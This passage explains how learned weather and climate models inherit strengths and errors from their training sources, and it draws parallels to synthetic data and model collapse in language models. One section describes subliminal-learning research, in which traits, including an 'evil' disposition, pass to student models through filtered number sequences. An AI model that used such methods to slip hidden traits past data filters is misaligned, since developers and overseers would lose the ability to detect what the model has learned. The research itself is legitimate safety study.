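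There is independent evidence that IMERG is closer than ERA5 to real rainfall in some respects. Schmitt and colleagues cite comparisons against radar and rain gauge networks in which it ranked first among global satellite products. In India, its relationship between rainfall intensity and temperature was also closer than ERA5's to that measured by gauges. So Laxmi's rainfall is probably more realistic than that of AIFS-CRPS, but 19 per cent may overstate the improvement.

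IMERG also has errors from converting satellite measurements into rainfall and calibrating the result. Its microwave estimates are unreliable over frozen ground, so the scores exclude everything beyond 60 degrees north and south. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026), in *WeatherNext 3*, report from an internal analysis that their own experimental product, PARDIG, agrees better with radars and gauges than IMERG does. PARDIG is itself the output of a neural network trained on measurements from a radar in space.

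WeatherNext 3 is a Google forecasting model that learns from both rainfall products, weather stations and analyses. Its temperature forecasts were tested more strictly than Laxmi's rainfall forecasts, because Rasp and colleagues scored them at the 5 per cent of land stations they had kept out of training. Its temperature errors there were still substantially lower than those of competing global models. The held-out stations can share some faults with the training stations, such as poor siting, but the model could not have learned the errors particular to each held-out station.

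Training on station data alone produced strong biases in places such as the Andes and the Himalayas, because most stations are in Europe and North America. The team sharply reduced these biases by adding 2,000 artificial stations an hour at random locations, with temperatures taken from ERA5 or ECMWF's operational data. Scores at the unseen stations did not get worse. Simulator output, despite its known errors, was a better guide to temperatures in the Himalayas than a network's extrapolation from stations in Europe.

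Results depend on the score as well as the reference. Biegert and colleagues compared GraphCast and two other learned models with ECMWF's physics-based forecast on record-breaking heat, cold and wind in 2022. As the reference, they used the analyses from which all four models had started. The physics-based model tended to do best when they counted only occasions when a record was broken. The learned models generally did better on scores that also penalised false alarms. The learned models forecast records too rarely and missed many, while the physics-based model forecast them more often and raised more false alarms.

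### When someone repairs the starting states

An emulator also depends on its teacher after training, because it needs a starting state for every forecast. ERA5 comes from the 2016 version of IFS, but daily forecasts start from the operational analysis, which has changed since then. *AIFS-SUBS*, a 2026 paper on forecasting several weeks ahead, notes that the ERA5 system has a coarser grid and takes sea temperatures and sea ice from outside datasets, whereas the newest version of IFS, Cycle 50r1, updates the ocean and ice during assimilation. The paper warns that such differences can cause a distribution shift, meaning that the model's inputs no longer resemble its training data.

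Developers often reduce this gap by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more relevant dataset. ECMWF fine-tuned AIFS v1.1 on seven years of operational analyses, from 2016 to early 2023.

ECMWF's analyses changed again in 2026, when it upgraded IFS from Cycle 49r1 to 50r1. To test how the change affected learned models, Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry (2026), in *Farewell to the external AI models*, started five of them from the new version's analyses every day from 21 January to 20 March. They compared the results with forecasts started from the old version's analyses. IFS itself became more accurate with the upgrade, but none of the learned models showed a clear overall benefit.

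| Model | Fine-tuned? | Effect of the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| IFS (physics-based) | – | More accurate |
| Pangu-Weather | No | About the same |
| FourCastNet | No | About the same |
| GraphCast | Yes | Less accurate |
| Aurora | Yes | Less accurate |
| AIFS v1.1 | Yes | Less accurate |

Part of the explanation is that the upgrade improved both IFS's formulas and its starting states. The learned models received only the new starting states, and their weights still reflected the old ones.

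Correcting an error in the analyses can make a student's forecasts worse. Suppose the old analyses made the air over Arctic sea ice one degree too warm. A student trained on them learns from these too-warm temperatures how cold northern Russia gets when the air blows in from the sea. The upgrade then removes the error. The student now receives a temperature one degree lower for the same air, so its forecasts for northern Russia are too cold.

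GraphCast's errors look somewhat like this. With the new starting states, its forecasts for north-eastern Europe and Russia became colder and less accurate. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues suggest that the new treatment of sea ice may be responsible but haven't confirmed it. Pangu-Weather's average temperatures barely changed.

Fine-tuning probably made the models more sensitive because it taught them the details of one set of analyses. A model trained only on ERA5 already starts from states unlike its training data, so a further change harms its forecasts less. An older experiment gives an idea of how such a model responds to unfamiliar input. *AtmoRep* (2023) gave its ERA5-trained network states from the operational IFS, and the output shifted back towards ERA5. That shift limits how much a change in the input can harm or improve the forecast.

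The test covered two winter months and five models that differ in much more than fine-tuning. The team scored each upper-atmosphere forecast against analyses from the same version of IFS that had supplied its starting state, so the reference changed along with the input. Near the surface, they used weather stations as the reference and found a similar but more variable pattern. The results describe changes in accuracy, so they don't show that the fine-tuned models became less accurate than the others.

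ECMWF responded by training AIFS further. *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways the team tried to adapt the model. ECMWF included trial data from the new cycle when fine-tuning version 2, and Google's team did the same for WeatherNext 3. ECMWF stopped running the four outside models in real time, partly because of the test and partly because newer models had overtaken them.

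### A correct record that has gone out of date

A student can also inherit a bias from data that were right when recorded. Landsberg and Barnes (2025), in *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate*, looked at winter land temperatures in three models trained on ERA5. Two of them, the weather models FourCastNet and Pangu-Weather, were trained on data centred on the late 1990s. Their two-day forecasts for the winters of 2020 to 2025 were too cold by an average of 0.35 and 0.26 degrees. Their forecasts resembled the climate of 15 to 20 years earlier.

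FourCastNet was 0.91 degrees too cold on the warmest tenth of its nine-day forecasts and had almost no bias on the coldest tenth. ERA5's older decades contain two to three times as many examples of today's cold extremes as of today's warm ones, so the model had fewer warm extremes to learn from. The third model, ACE2, is a successor to ACE trained on ERA5 instead of free-running simulation. It was also about 0.35 degrees too cold, even though it received the carbon dioxide concentration as an input.

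The two weather models' forecasts started from the US weather service's analyses, so part of their bias could come from differences between those analyses and ERA5. Such differences can't explain the error in ACE2, which started from ERA5 and ran on its own for decades.

### Learning without a reanalysis

ECMWF trained AIFS-DOP on satellite and conventional observations instead of simulator output, and used neither ERA5 nor any other reanalysis as a training target. For each moment, the model reconstructs the state of the whole atmosphere from the preceding 30 hours of observations. ECMWF used it to produce a trial reanalysis for 1981 to 2022, with a state every six hours at a spacing of about 112 km. After training, generating the 42 years took less than one working day.

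The team checked the result against observations that had not been used to train AIFS-DOP or produce ERA5. Its errors in upper-level winds were close to ERA5's at the same resolution. For some surface variables, its accuracy was between that of ERA5 and ERA5's predecessor, ERA-Interim. It also reproduced the main storm tracks, El Niño and the long-term warming. AIFS-DOP learned much of the physical balance between wind and pressure without being given the equations.

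AIFS-DOP fell short of ERA5 in several ways. It made very dry parts of the atmosphere too humid, especially near the poles and in the stratosphere. It contained less small-scale motion and represented some of the north–south circulation less well. It also underestimated the strength of hurricanes, as one would expect at a resolution of 112 km. A higher resolution might fix some of these faults, but it can't replace missing measurements. Where measurements are missing, ERA5 can still calculate a plausible value from physics.

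A related ECMWF model, GraphDOP, makes forecasts from observations alone. Boucher, Alexe and colleagues compared it with IFS for June 2022 in *AI-DOP*, using observations as the reference. For temperature near the ground in the northern hemisphere outside the tropics, GraphDOP started with an error of 1.8 degrees, against 2.4 for IFS at the same resolution, and remained more accurate until day four. Its near-surface winds were more accurate for the full ten days. Higher in the atmosphere, it matched IFS for roughly the first day and was then less accurate, most clearly for the large pressure patterns that steer the weather.

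This test favours GraphDOP near the ground, because GraphDOP is trained to predict station readings while IFS calculates averages over grid boxes. GraphDOP's errors were also larger in winter, which the team attributes partly to a lack of observations of winter conditions such as snow. Even so, GraphDOP learned without a simulator, so its lead near the ground suggests that observations contain useful information that is lost in the usual method of processing them through a simulator.

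More observations could also help models trained on reanalysis. In experiments described in a 2026 ECMWF memorandum, researchers withheld some types of observation from the assimilation system. For most of these types, AIFS forecasts lost more accuracy than IFS forecasts did, although AIFS remained more accurate overall. The forecasts of a learned model that no longer has a simulator's drift may depend more on the quality of the starting state.

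### Traits that pass through filtered data

Anyone who compares ERA5 with rain gauges can see that it has too much drizzle, but language models can inherit traits from training data that would look normal to a reader. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and named it subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the researchers' method. They tell a teacher model that it is obsessed with cats, for instance, then ask it to continue lists of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. They then train a student on only these lists, which never mention cats, and ask it to name its favourite animal. The student sometimes names cats, and may add a cat pun.

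Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. It did not appear when the teacher and student came from different base models. The instruction about cats probably changes slightly which numbers the teacher tends to produce. If so, a student with the same starting weights can match those tendencies most easily by changing in the same direction as the teacher, which also gives it the interest in cats.

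Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, asked what happens as the amount of data grows. For each trait they used two teachers, one with the trait and one without. Both answered the same prompts, usually with numbers only, and the team removed any output that mentioned the trait. They then trained one student on each teacher's data and measured

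effect of the trait = score of the student with the trait's teacher − score of the student with the ordinary teacher

The second student is a control, because training on long lists of numbers could by itself change a model's favourite animal.

With 1,000 examples, the students often picked up a trait close to the teacher's. A teacher that liked tigers produced a student that liked lions, and one that liked dolphins produced a student that liked whales. With 40,000 examples, the teacher's animal showed the largest increase in 14 of 16 cases, compared with 2 of 16 at the start. When the total was fixed at 60,000 training rows, more unique rows gave a stronger effect, so the amount of training was not the only factor.

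Averaging many examples can reveal a small, consistent shift for the same reason that a majority vote cancels independent errors. If a trait shifts each example by one hundredth of the random variation between examples, the ratio of the shift to the noise in an average of n examples is 0.01 × √n, which is about 0.3 for 1,000 examples and 2 for 40,000.

More serious traits also passed from teacher to student. Dong and colleagues instructed one teacher to be evil, filtered its data and trained students on the filtered data. They asked the students 300 questions, and both language models and people judged the answers.

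| Training examples from the evil teacher | Unsafe answers (model judges) | Unsafe answers (human judges) |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 2.0% | 3.3% |
| 10,000 | 10.7% | 11.7% |
| 20,000 | 23.0% | 25.3% |
| 40,000 | 33.7% | 38.0% |

When asked for a quick way to make money, the control student suggested selling unused items online, while the evil teacher's students suggested scams. Students can also inherit useful abilities. Those trained only on numbers from a teacher with extra mathematics training improved more on two mathematics tests than control students did.

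Dong and colleagues also found some transfer between different model families, which Cloud and colleagues had not. This transfer was noisier and became clear only after comparison with the control students. The two results may be compatible if the effect between families is so weak that detecting it takes more data or a better control.

It isn't clear how far this applies to ordinary distillation. The researchers deliberately gave their teachers strong traits, and some of the rarer animals and plants showed no clear effect. Dong and colleagues trained their students with LoRA, a method that saves compute by leaving the original weights fixed and training a small set of additional ones. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that the effect comes from this method. If so, a developer who trains all of a model's weights may have less to worry about. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning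 service works, so outsiders can't check whether the same explanation holds for the GPT models.

If the effect does occur in practice, filtering is a weak defence, because no single example contains anything to remove. Schmitt and colleagues replaced ERA5's rainfall with measurements from another source instead of trying to filter out the drizzle. They could do this because they already knew that the rainfall was wrong. Dong and colleagues likewise knew which trait to test for, and had an otherwise identical teacher without it. A developer distilling a commercial model usually has neither advantage. Dong and colleagues recommend testing students on as much data as the planned training will use, since a trial with 1,000 examples could miss a trait that 40,000 would reveal.

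## Training mostly on simulated data with a short observed record

ERA5 contains thousands of examples of how the weather changes from one day to the next, but only a few dozen examples of each season since satellite records began. A model that forecasts months ahead therefore has little to learn from. Researchers often pretrain these models on a large, less relevant dataset, such as thousands of years of simulated climate, and then fine-tune them on the short observed record.

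### How much forty years contain

Forty years is 14,610 days, but neighbouring days resemble one another, so the record holds fewer independent examples than that. If N is the number of examples and r is the correlation between one example and the next, a common estimate is

independent examples ≈ N × (1 − r) / (1 + r)

The correlations in this table are round numbers chosen for illustration.

| Record | Examples | Correlation | Independent examples |
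|---|---|---|---|
| Daily weather, 40 years | 14,610 days | 0.7 | about 2,600 |
| Monthly Pacific sea temperature, 40 years | 480 months | 0.9 | about 25 |
| The same, 11,000 simulated years | 132,000 months | 0.9 | about 6,900 |

A network with millions of weights can easily memorise 25 outcomes. It then overfits, meaning it learns accidental details of its training examples and does worse on new ones.

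Simulated examples are plentiful but biased. Suppose a forecaster wants to know how much a warm Pacific raises winter temperatures in some region, and the effect varies from case to case by about 2 degrees. An average of 25 observed cases has a typical error of 2/√25 = 0.4 degrees. An average of 6,900 simulated cases has almost no chance error, so if the simulator itself is typically wrong by 0.3 degrees, the simulated estimate is better. Combining the two with the weights used in data assimilation reduces the error to 0.24 degrees.

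With 2,600 observed cases, the estimate from observations would have an error of only 0.04 degrees, and simulated data would barely improve it. Simulated data should therefore help more with seasonal forecasts than with daily ones.

### El Niño

Forecasting El Niño was an early test of this approach. El Niño is a warming of the tropical Pacific that returns every few years, part of a cycle of warm and cool phases called the El Niño/Southern Oscillation (ENSO). In *Deep learning for multi-year ENSO forecasts* (2019), Ham, Kim and Luo trained a convolutional network to predict the average sea surface temperature of a central Pacific region up to 23 months ahead. The network received three months of maps of sea surface temperature and of the heat stored in the top 300 metres of the ocean.

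Global ocean temperature records start in 1871, which gives fewer than 150 examples of each calendar month. Ham and colleagues added simulations from CMIP5, an international collection of climate model runs. They used 21 models, according to *Explore the Ideology of Deep Learning in ENSO Forecasts* (2026). If each simulation covered about 140 years, the models provided nearly 3,000 examples of each calendar month. The team trained the network on the simulations first, then on a reanalysis of 1871 to 1973. They tested it on 1984 to 2017, leaving a ten-year gap so that slow changes in the ocean could not carry over from the training years into the test years.

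The network's forecasts had a correlation above 0.5 with the real temperatures up to 17 months ahead. SINTEX-F, a leading physics-based system, had a correlation of 0.37 at 17 months. Beyond six months, the network beat all the physics-based systems in the comparison.

Ham and colleagues compared the network with separate forecasting systems that start from the observed ocean. The CMIP5 runs used to train it were free-running simulations, not forecasts of particular years, and the network had also learned from a century of reanalysis. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the network outperformed the simulators whose output it was trained on.

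A second network in the same study is more informative because it trained only on simulations. It predicted whether an El Niño would be strongest in the central Pacific, the eastern Pacific or both. The team left out the reanalysis because all the El Niños it contained for the training years were of one type. The network predicted the right type a year ahead 66.7 per cent of the time, just above the range of 12.5 to 62.5 per cent that random guesses would score in 95 per cent of trials. None of the physics-based systems did significantly better than chance.

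*Improving seasonal forecast using probabilistic deep learning* (2020) argues that simulations may contain more predictive information than physics-based forecasts extract from them. It cites an even simpler method, in which researchers searched old simulations for ocean states that resembled the present one and used what happened next in those simulations as the forecast. These forecasts were about as good as those of physics-based systems. If this is right, Ham and colleagues' network found patterns that the simulators already reproduced, and did not have to correct the simulators' physics.

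Pretraining can also make forecasts worse. *Diffusion Models Bridge Deep Learning and Physics in ENSO Forecasting* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of an El Niño model on the years 2000 to 2023. The version pretrained on CMIP6, the successor to CMIP5, kept a correlation above 0.5 for 7 months, compared with 14 months for the version trained only on an observational reanalysis of 1940 to 1999. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to biases in the simulations, which the network has to unlearn. But 24 years contain only a few El Niños, and the typical size of the errors was similar in both versions, so the true difference may be smaller than a factor of two.

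Another option is a method that needs less data. *Entropic learning enables skilful forecasts of ENSO phase* (2025) describes a model that predicts warm and cool phases up to two years ahead and was trained only on satellite-era observations and reanalysis.

### Weather five days ahead

Rasp and Thuerey (2020), in *Data-driven medium-range weather prediction with a Resnet pretrained on climate simulations*, applied pretraining to ordinary weather forecasting. They trained a neural network first on 150 years of output from one climate model, MPI-ESM-HR, and then on ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015. The grid was very coarse, with more than 600 km between points at the equator.

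The table shows typical errors five days ahead, measured against ERA5. The first column gives the error in the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hPa, about 5.5 km up. This height is used to describe large weather systems. The heights are converted from the paper's units.

| Forecast | Height error | Near-surface temperature error |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on ERA5 only | 56 m | 2.06° |
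| Network trained on simulation only | 56 m | 2.59° |
| Network trained on simulation, then ERA5 | 51 m | 1.92° |
| ECMWF model run on a coarse grid | 47 m | 2.44° |
| ECMWF operational forecast | 34 m | 1.77° |

The network trained only on simulations predicted large weather systems as well as the network trained on ERA5, but it did clearly worse near the ground. Pretraining on simulations and then training on ERA5 gave lower errors on both measures than training on either source alone. This combination did not improve rainfall forecasts, probably because climate models simulate rainfall less realistically than large-scale winds and pressure.

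These figures come from networks that could forecast any time up to five days ahead. Rasp and Thuerey also trained a separate network for each forecast time. Among these, the published five-day errors of the ERA5-only and simulation-only networks are identical for three variables, which looks like a copying mistake.

Rasp and Thuerey didn't test MPI-ESM-HR as a forecaster, so again we can't directly compare the networks with the simulator whose output they trained on. Their best networks roughly matched the coarse ECMWF model on height, but nobody had tuned that model for such a coarse grid. The networks' forecasts were also blurry, and by day five their rainfall maps contained no extreme events.

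Forty years of ERA5 data was enough to train emulators for forecasts of several days, as the count of independent examples would suggest. In 2020, Rasp and Thuerey thought there was unlikely to be enough data for learned models to challenge the best physics-based forecasts, but emulators trained on ERA5, without climate simulations, were challenging them within about three years. The short record is a more serious problem for forecasts several weeks ahead.

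### A learned model as the teacher

*Long-Range Distillation* (Martin, Brenowitz and colleagues, 2025) used a neural network to generate the simulated climate. The teacher model was DLESyM, the atmosphere-and-ocean emulator trained on reanalysis. It tracks only eight atmospheric variables and sea surface temperature, and steps forward six hours at a time.

The team started 200 DLESyM runs from dates between 2008 and 2016 and continued each for 90 simulated years, 18,000 years in total. This took four hours on 96 graphics processors. Although some runs started only about two weeks apart, their weather soon diverged.

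Some runs became unstable before the end. The paper gives the share as about 14 per cent, but its appendix lists 162 stable runs out of 200, which implies 19 per cent. A retrained copy of DLESyM seems to be at fault, because the original stayed stable for its first 100 years when started from the same states. Martin and colleagues discarded every unstable run, which left about 15,000 simulated years. They used about 11,000 for training and kept the rest for checking.

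Discarding these runs works like a crude verifier. It removes simulations that break down but keeps stable ones that are wrong in less obvious ways. For example, El Niño is weaker in DLESyM than in reality.

The 15,000 simulated years contain no new observations. DLESyM learned a rule for short steps from ERA5, which has many independent examples of how weather changes over six hours. Applying that rule repeatedly produces seasons that never happened but follow from the rule. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, because the simulation only puts existing information into a form that a long-range forecast model can learn from.

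The student is a diffusion model, which generates realistic examples by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. It takes the daily average weather for each of the past four days and generates a possible map of the average weather over days 25 to 31. Different starting noise gives a different map, so repeated sampling produces an ensemble. The student reaches this period in a single time step, while DLESyM takes 126 six-hour steps. Martin and colleagues also trained separate students to forecast day 7 and the average of days 70 to 98.

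### A test inside the simulated world

Martin and colleagues first treated an unused DLESyM simulation as the real world. The teacher, DLESyM, would have no error in this test if it started from the exact state, so the team added errors to the starting states. These errors were large enough to make DLESyM's seven-day forecasts about as inaccurate as ECMWF's real ones.

The next table gives the CRPS, the ensemble score explained earlier, for near-surface temperature. Lower scores are better. "Climatology" is an ensemble of the weather on the same dates in 20 other years, with no information about current conditions.

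| | Teacher | Student | Climatology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks ahead, land | 1.15 | 1.18 | 1.16 |
| 4 weeks ahead, ocean | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| 12 weeks ahead, land | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| 12 weeks ahead, ocean | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

Averaged over the globe, the student's error was 3 to 7 per cent larger than its teacher's. The student was more accurate than climatology over the oceans, which change slowly, but slightly less accurate over land.

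At seven days, the student overtook the teacher in forecasting large weather systems. DLESyM's ensemble was overconfident because its members all stayed close to the forecast implied by the slightly wrong starting state. The student generated a wider range of outcomes, and its average was more accurate. Martin and colleagues say the teacher could gain the same benefit by representing its own uncertainty better. The student's advantage over this particular ensemble therefore doesn't mean it had learned more about DLESyM's world than DLESyM itself contains.

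The student soon overfitted when trained on 40 years of simulation, about the length of the ERA5 record. Training on 11,000 years instead lowered its four-week temperature error by 14 per cent, with no sign of overfitting. The gains became smaller as the dataset grew, either because the simulation had already covered most of the variety in DLESyM's climate or because the student was too small to use more data.

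Another experiment separated the number of examples from their variety. The team drew 40 years' worth of days at random from the whole 11,000 years, or just over one day per year. A student trained on these days had fewer examples than one trained on 100 consecutive years, but they were much closer to independent, and it reached a lower validation loss.

### Fine-tuning for the real world

DLESyM's climate differs from the real one, so Martin and colleagues fine-tuned the student on ERA5 for 1980 to 2016. They adjusted only the first layer, the last block and some parts in between, leaving most of the weights fixed, and made each adjustment about a tenth as large as in pretraining. These limits let the student adapt what it learned from DLESyM to real conditions without memorising the 37-year record.

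Fine-tuning removed only part of the mismatch. The team also had to subtract the student's average error over the previous 20 years, as forecasters routinely do for physics-based models at this range. Over land, the student was 11 per cent worse than climatology before this correction and 3 per cent worse after it.

The real-world test covered temperature forecasts four weeks ahead from 2018 to 2022, with ERA5 as the reference. The table gives the improvement in CRPS over climatology, so higher is better and a negative value means the forecast was worse than climatology.

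| Forecast | Land | Ocean |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model, ERA5 only | −6.8% | 2.8% |
| Diffusion model, DLESyM then ERA5 | −2.9% | 6.1% |
| Linear model, DLESyM only | −0.2% | 0.4% |
| Linear model, ERA5 only | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| Linear model, DLESyM and ERA5 | 2.5% | 7.4% |
| ECMWF ensemble | −0.7% | 10.9% |

Pretraining improved the diffusion model over both land and ocean, but a much simpler linear model beat it. ECMWF's physics-based ensemble was still the best over the oceans. Over land, no system had a statistically clear advantage over climatology in the global average.

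The study doesn't report real-world scores for DLESyM itself, so it can't show whether either student outperformed its teacher. ERA5 supplied DLESyM's training data, the fine-tuning data and the test reference, so errors in ERA5 would not show up in these scores. The experiment also covers only one generation.

### Why the linear model did well

The linear model predicts each part of the future temperature map as a weighted sum of the current departures from normal. It represents every map as a mixture of K fixed patterns, from very broad to finely detailed, which keeps the number of weights to a manageable K × K.

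With ERA5 alone, the best choice was 50 patterns, or 2,500 weights. Any more and the model overfitted. With DLESyM's help it could use 350 patterns, or 122,500 weights. Martin and colleagues chose the weights G that minimise

squared error on ERA5 + λ × |G − G(DLESyM)|²

Here G(DLESyM) is the set of weights fitted to the simulation, and λ sets how strongly the model should stay close to it. If the patterns vary independently, this has a simple solution. For a pattern whose strength has variance v, each weight is

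w × (ERA5 estimate) + (1 − w) × (DLESyM estimate), where w = v / (v + λ)

This is the same kind of weighted average that data assimilation uses. With the value of λ that worked best, ERA5 gets 31 per cent of the weight for a pattern of average variance, 82 per cent for a pattern with ten times that variance, and 4 per cent for one with a tenth of it. ERA5 therefore largely determines the high-variance patterns, which it samples well, and the simulation largely determines the low-variance ones.

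Over the oceans, the linear model fitted only to DLESyM was barely better than climatology, but adding the same simulated data to ERA5 raised the improvement from 2.8 to 7.4 per cent. Simulated data that is almost useless by itself can therefore still be valuable when a small amount of observed data corrects it.

Whether simulated data helps depends on how the student is trained. Martin and colleagues also tried a network that predicted which of five temperature ranges would occur. It learned very little from the 11,000 simulated years, and after fine-tuning it was no better than a network trained on ERA5 from scratch. They describe these trials as informal, but the failure suggests a large simulated dataset doesn't help if the training method can't extract the weak signal in it.

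### Mixing synthetic and human text

Developers of language models have a similar shortage, because good human-written text is limited. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models to find out how much synthetic text can help. The models had up to 3 billion weights, and the datasets had up to 200 billion tokens (words and word fragments). The human text came from CommonCrawl, a collection of web pages, and Mistral-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion weights, generated the synthetic text.

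The team compared three kinds of synthetic text:

| Type | How the teacher wrote it | Result when used alone | Best share in a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-quality rephrasing | Rewrote a web page in clear, Wikipedia-like prose | No clear gain over web text | About 30% |
| Question-and-answer rephrasing | Turned a web page into questions and answers | No clear gain over web text | About 50% at small scales, falling towards 30% |
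| Textbooks | Wrote new chapters from keywords | Clearly worse than web text | Under 5% at small scales, rising with scale |

Rephrased text resembles reanalysis in that each passage is based on something a person wrote. The textbooks are closer to free-running simulation, since the teacher model generates them from a few keywords. This may be why the textbooks did worse when used alone, although Kang and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

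As with the linear weather model, combining sources gave the best results. Kang and colleagues measured loss, which is lower when a model predicts the next token more accurately, on human-written text from many fields. With large datasets, a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than web text alone. Raising the synthetic share from one third to two thirds made little difference for rephrased text but mattered more for synthetic textbooks. A mixture with one third textbooks overtook web text alone after about 20 billion tokens, while a mixture with two thirds remained worse.

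The figure of 30 per cent is approximate. The detailed search tested shares of 20 and 50 per cent but nothing in between, so the estimate probably involves some interpolation. The main experiments, which used 33 and 67 per cent, are consistent with it. Larger models benefited less from a high synthetic share. The team projected results for models of up to 400 billion weights, far larger than any it trained.

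Rephrasing removes clutter and bad writing, which may explain part of the gain because the web pages in the comparison were unfiltered. A developer who already filters web pages carefully might gain less. Kang and colleagues compared the students with models trained on web text, not with Mistral, so the study doesn't show a student exceeding its teacher.

A larger teacher didn't reliably help. In a separate test with Llama 3 models as teachers, text from the 8-billion-weight model was more useful than text from the 3-billion one. Text from the 70-billion model was no better than text from the 8-billion one for questions and answers, and consistently worse for high-quality rephrasing. This agrees with Hu and colleagues' finding that the most accurate teacher is not always the best one.

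*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) studies a case closer to the weather problem, in which the amount of human text is fixed but computing power is not. The teacher model rewrites each human document several times, and a student model with 300 million weights trains on both the originals and the rewrites. The rewrites average 708 tokens, compared with 1,243 for the originals, so they probably omit some detail.

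The student in this design trains on two streams of text, one with only human documents and one with both rewrites and originals. With four rewrites of each document and half the training text from each stream, only about 35 per cent of the tokens are synthetic, so a "50 per cent mixture" can mean different things in different papers. The design also repeats the human documents many times, whereas the weather studies used the observed record mostly at the end, for fine-tuning. Kang and colleagues mixed the two kinds of text throughout a single stage of training, so their results don't show whether language models would do better with the human text last.

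## Why repeated training on model output can collapse

Most of the students described so far learned from their teacher once. In self-distillation, where the training repeats, accuracy improved for a few rounds and then fell. Longer chains, in which each model learns from the previous model's output, can end in model collapse. A very small example shows that this can happen even if every model fits its training data as well as possible.

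### Refitting a bell curve

Suppose July afternoon temperatures at a weather station follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 20 degrees and a standard deviation of 5. A modeller takes n readings and fits a Gaussian to them. She then draws n artificial readings from the fitted curve, fits a new Gaussian to those alone, and repeats.

The standard method, maximum likelihood, picks the curve that makes the readings most probable. Its mean m is the average of the readings, and its variance v is the average squared distance from m. For any set of readings,

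average of (reading − true mean)² = v + (m − true mean)²

On average, the left side equals the true variance σ². The last term is the squared error of an average of n readings, which is σ²/n on average. The expected variance of the fitted curve is therefore

E[v] = σ² − σ²/n = σ² (1 − 1/n)

The next generation loses the same fraction of what is left, so after k generations

expected variance = σ² (1 − 1/n)ᵏ

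With 100 readings per generation, each generation removes 1 per cent of the remaining variance. About 37 per cent of the original variance is left after 100 generations, and less than 1 per cent after 500.

As the variance shrinks, the error in the mean grows, because the expected variance and the expected squared error of the mean always add up to σ². After 100 generations, the mean is therefore typically off by about 4 degrees, and the models predict a narrow range of temperatures around the wrong value.

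Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias, so the expected variance stays at σ². But *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1. To see how both can be true, suppose each generation multiplies the variance by either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal probability. The average factor is 1, but one increase and one decrease together multiply the variance by 0.75. Over many generations, the variance shrinks in most chains of models but grows very large in a few, which keeps the average constant.

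With 100 readings, a typical chain keeps about 36 per cent of its variance after 100 generations under the corrected formula and about 13 per cent under maximum likelihood. This agrees with *Improving Fairness and Mitigating MADness in Generative Models* (2024), which found that removing bias from the fitting method slows collapse.

Larger samples slow the loss of variance much more. With n readings per generation, the expected variance takes about 0.69 × n generations to halve, or 690,000 generations for a million readings. Growing the sample can prevent almost all of the loss. If the modeller starts with 100 readings and doubles the number each generation, the total loss never exceeds about 2 per cent. In the master's thesis *Context Collapse*, Ott (2025) proves that, for Gaussian fitting and linear regression, collapse occurs unless the data grow fast enough or the modeller keeps the old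 data.

### Why rare events go first

A small loss of variance has a large effect far from the mean. When 37 per cent of the variance is left, the standard deviation has fallen from 5 degrees to 3. If the mean stays the same, the share of days above 25 degrees falls from 16 to 5 per cent, and the share above 35 degrees falls from 1 in 740 to about 1 in 2.8 million.

A model that only records how often each event occurred loses rare events altogether. An event with probability p is missing from a sample of n with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Once the event is missing, no later model can produce it. The table gives this probability for samples of 100.

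| True frequency of the event | Missing from the first sample | Lost by the tenth generation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | under 20% |
| 1% | 37% | about 84% |
| 0.1% | 90% | about 98% |

Shumailov and colleagues show that a chain of this kind always ends with a single outcome repeated forever. The chance that a particular outcome is the one that remains equals its original frequency, so the remaining outcome is usually a common one.

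Neural networks can generalise between examples, which gives them some protection from collapse, but even the first generation may be weak on extremes. *Score-based generative emulation of impact-relevant Earth system model outputs* (2025) compared an emulator with the climate model it had learned from. The emulator's error on extreme values mostly stayed within 10 per cent, but it grew for the rarest ones because they provide less training signal.

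Large datasets don't fully protect rare subjects either. A collection of a million web pages may contain only ten about a minor language, so the sample size n for that language is closer to ten than to a million.

The way developers sample from a model can also remove rare outputs. In the earlier chess example, a sampling temperature of 0.5 made the best of four moves more likely. Suppose each new model copies the resulting moves perfectly and the developers sample from it at 0.5 again.

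| Generation | Best move | Second | Third | Worst move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original players | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| 1 | 53% | 30% | 13% | 3% |
| 2 | 72% | 23% | 5% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 91% | 9% | 0.4% | 0.001% |

This loss of variety occurs even with unlimited data. It makes a chess model stronger as long as the most common move is the best one. A weather emulator trained the same way would soon stop producing unusual storms.

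### The experiments that named the problem

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a Meta language model with 125 million weights. They fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text, then cut the original text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. They trained the next model on these continuations. They repeated this for nine generations and ran the whole experiment five times.

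The experiment measured perplexity on real Wikipedia text. Fine-tuning on real text lowered it from 115 to 34, which means the model was as uncertain about the next token as if it had to choose among 34 equally likely ones. In one version of the experiment, later models saw none of the original continuations, and perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. In the other, a random tenth of each generation's training data came from the original text, and performance fell only slightly.

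The real text probably explains most of that difference, but the second version also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five. Even the worse models predicted Wikipedia text better than OPT-125m had before fine-tuning.

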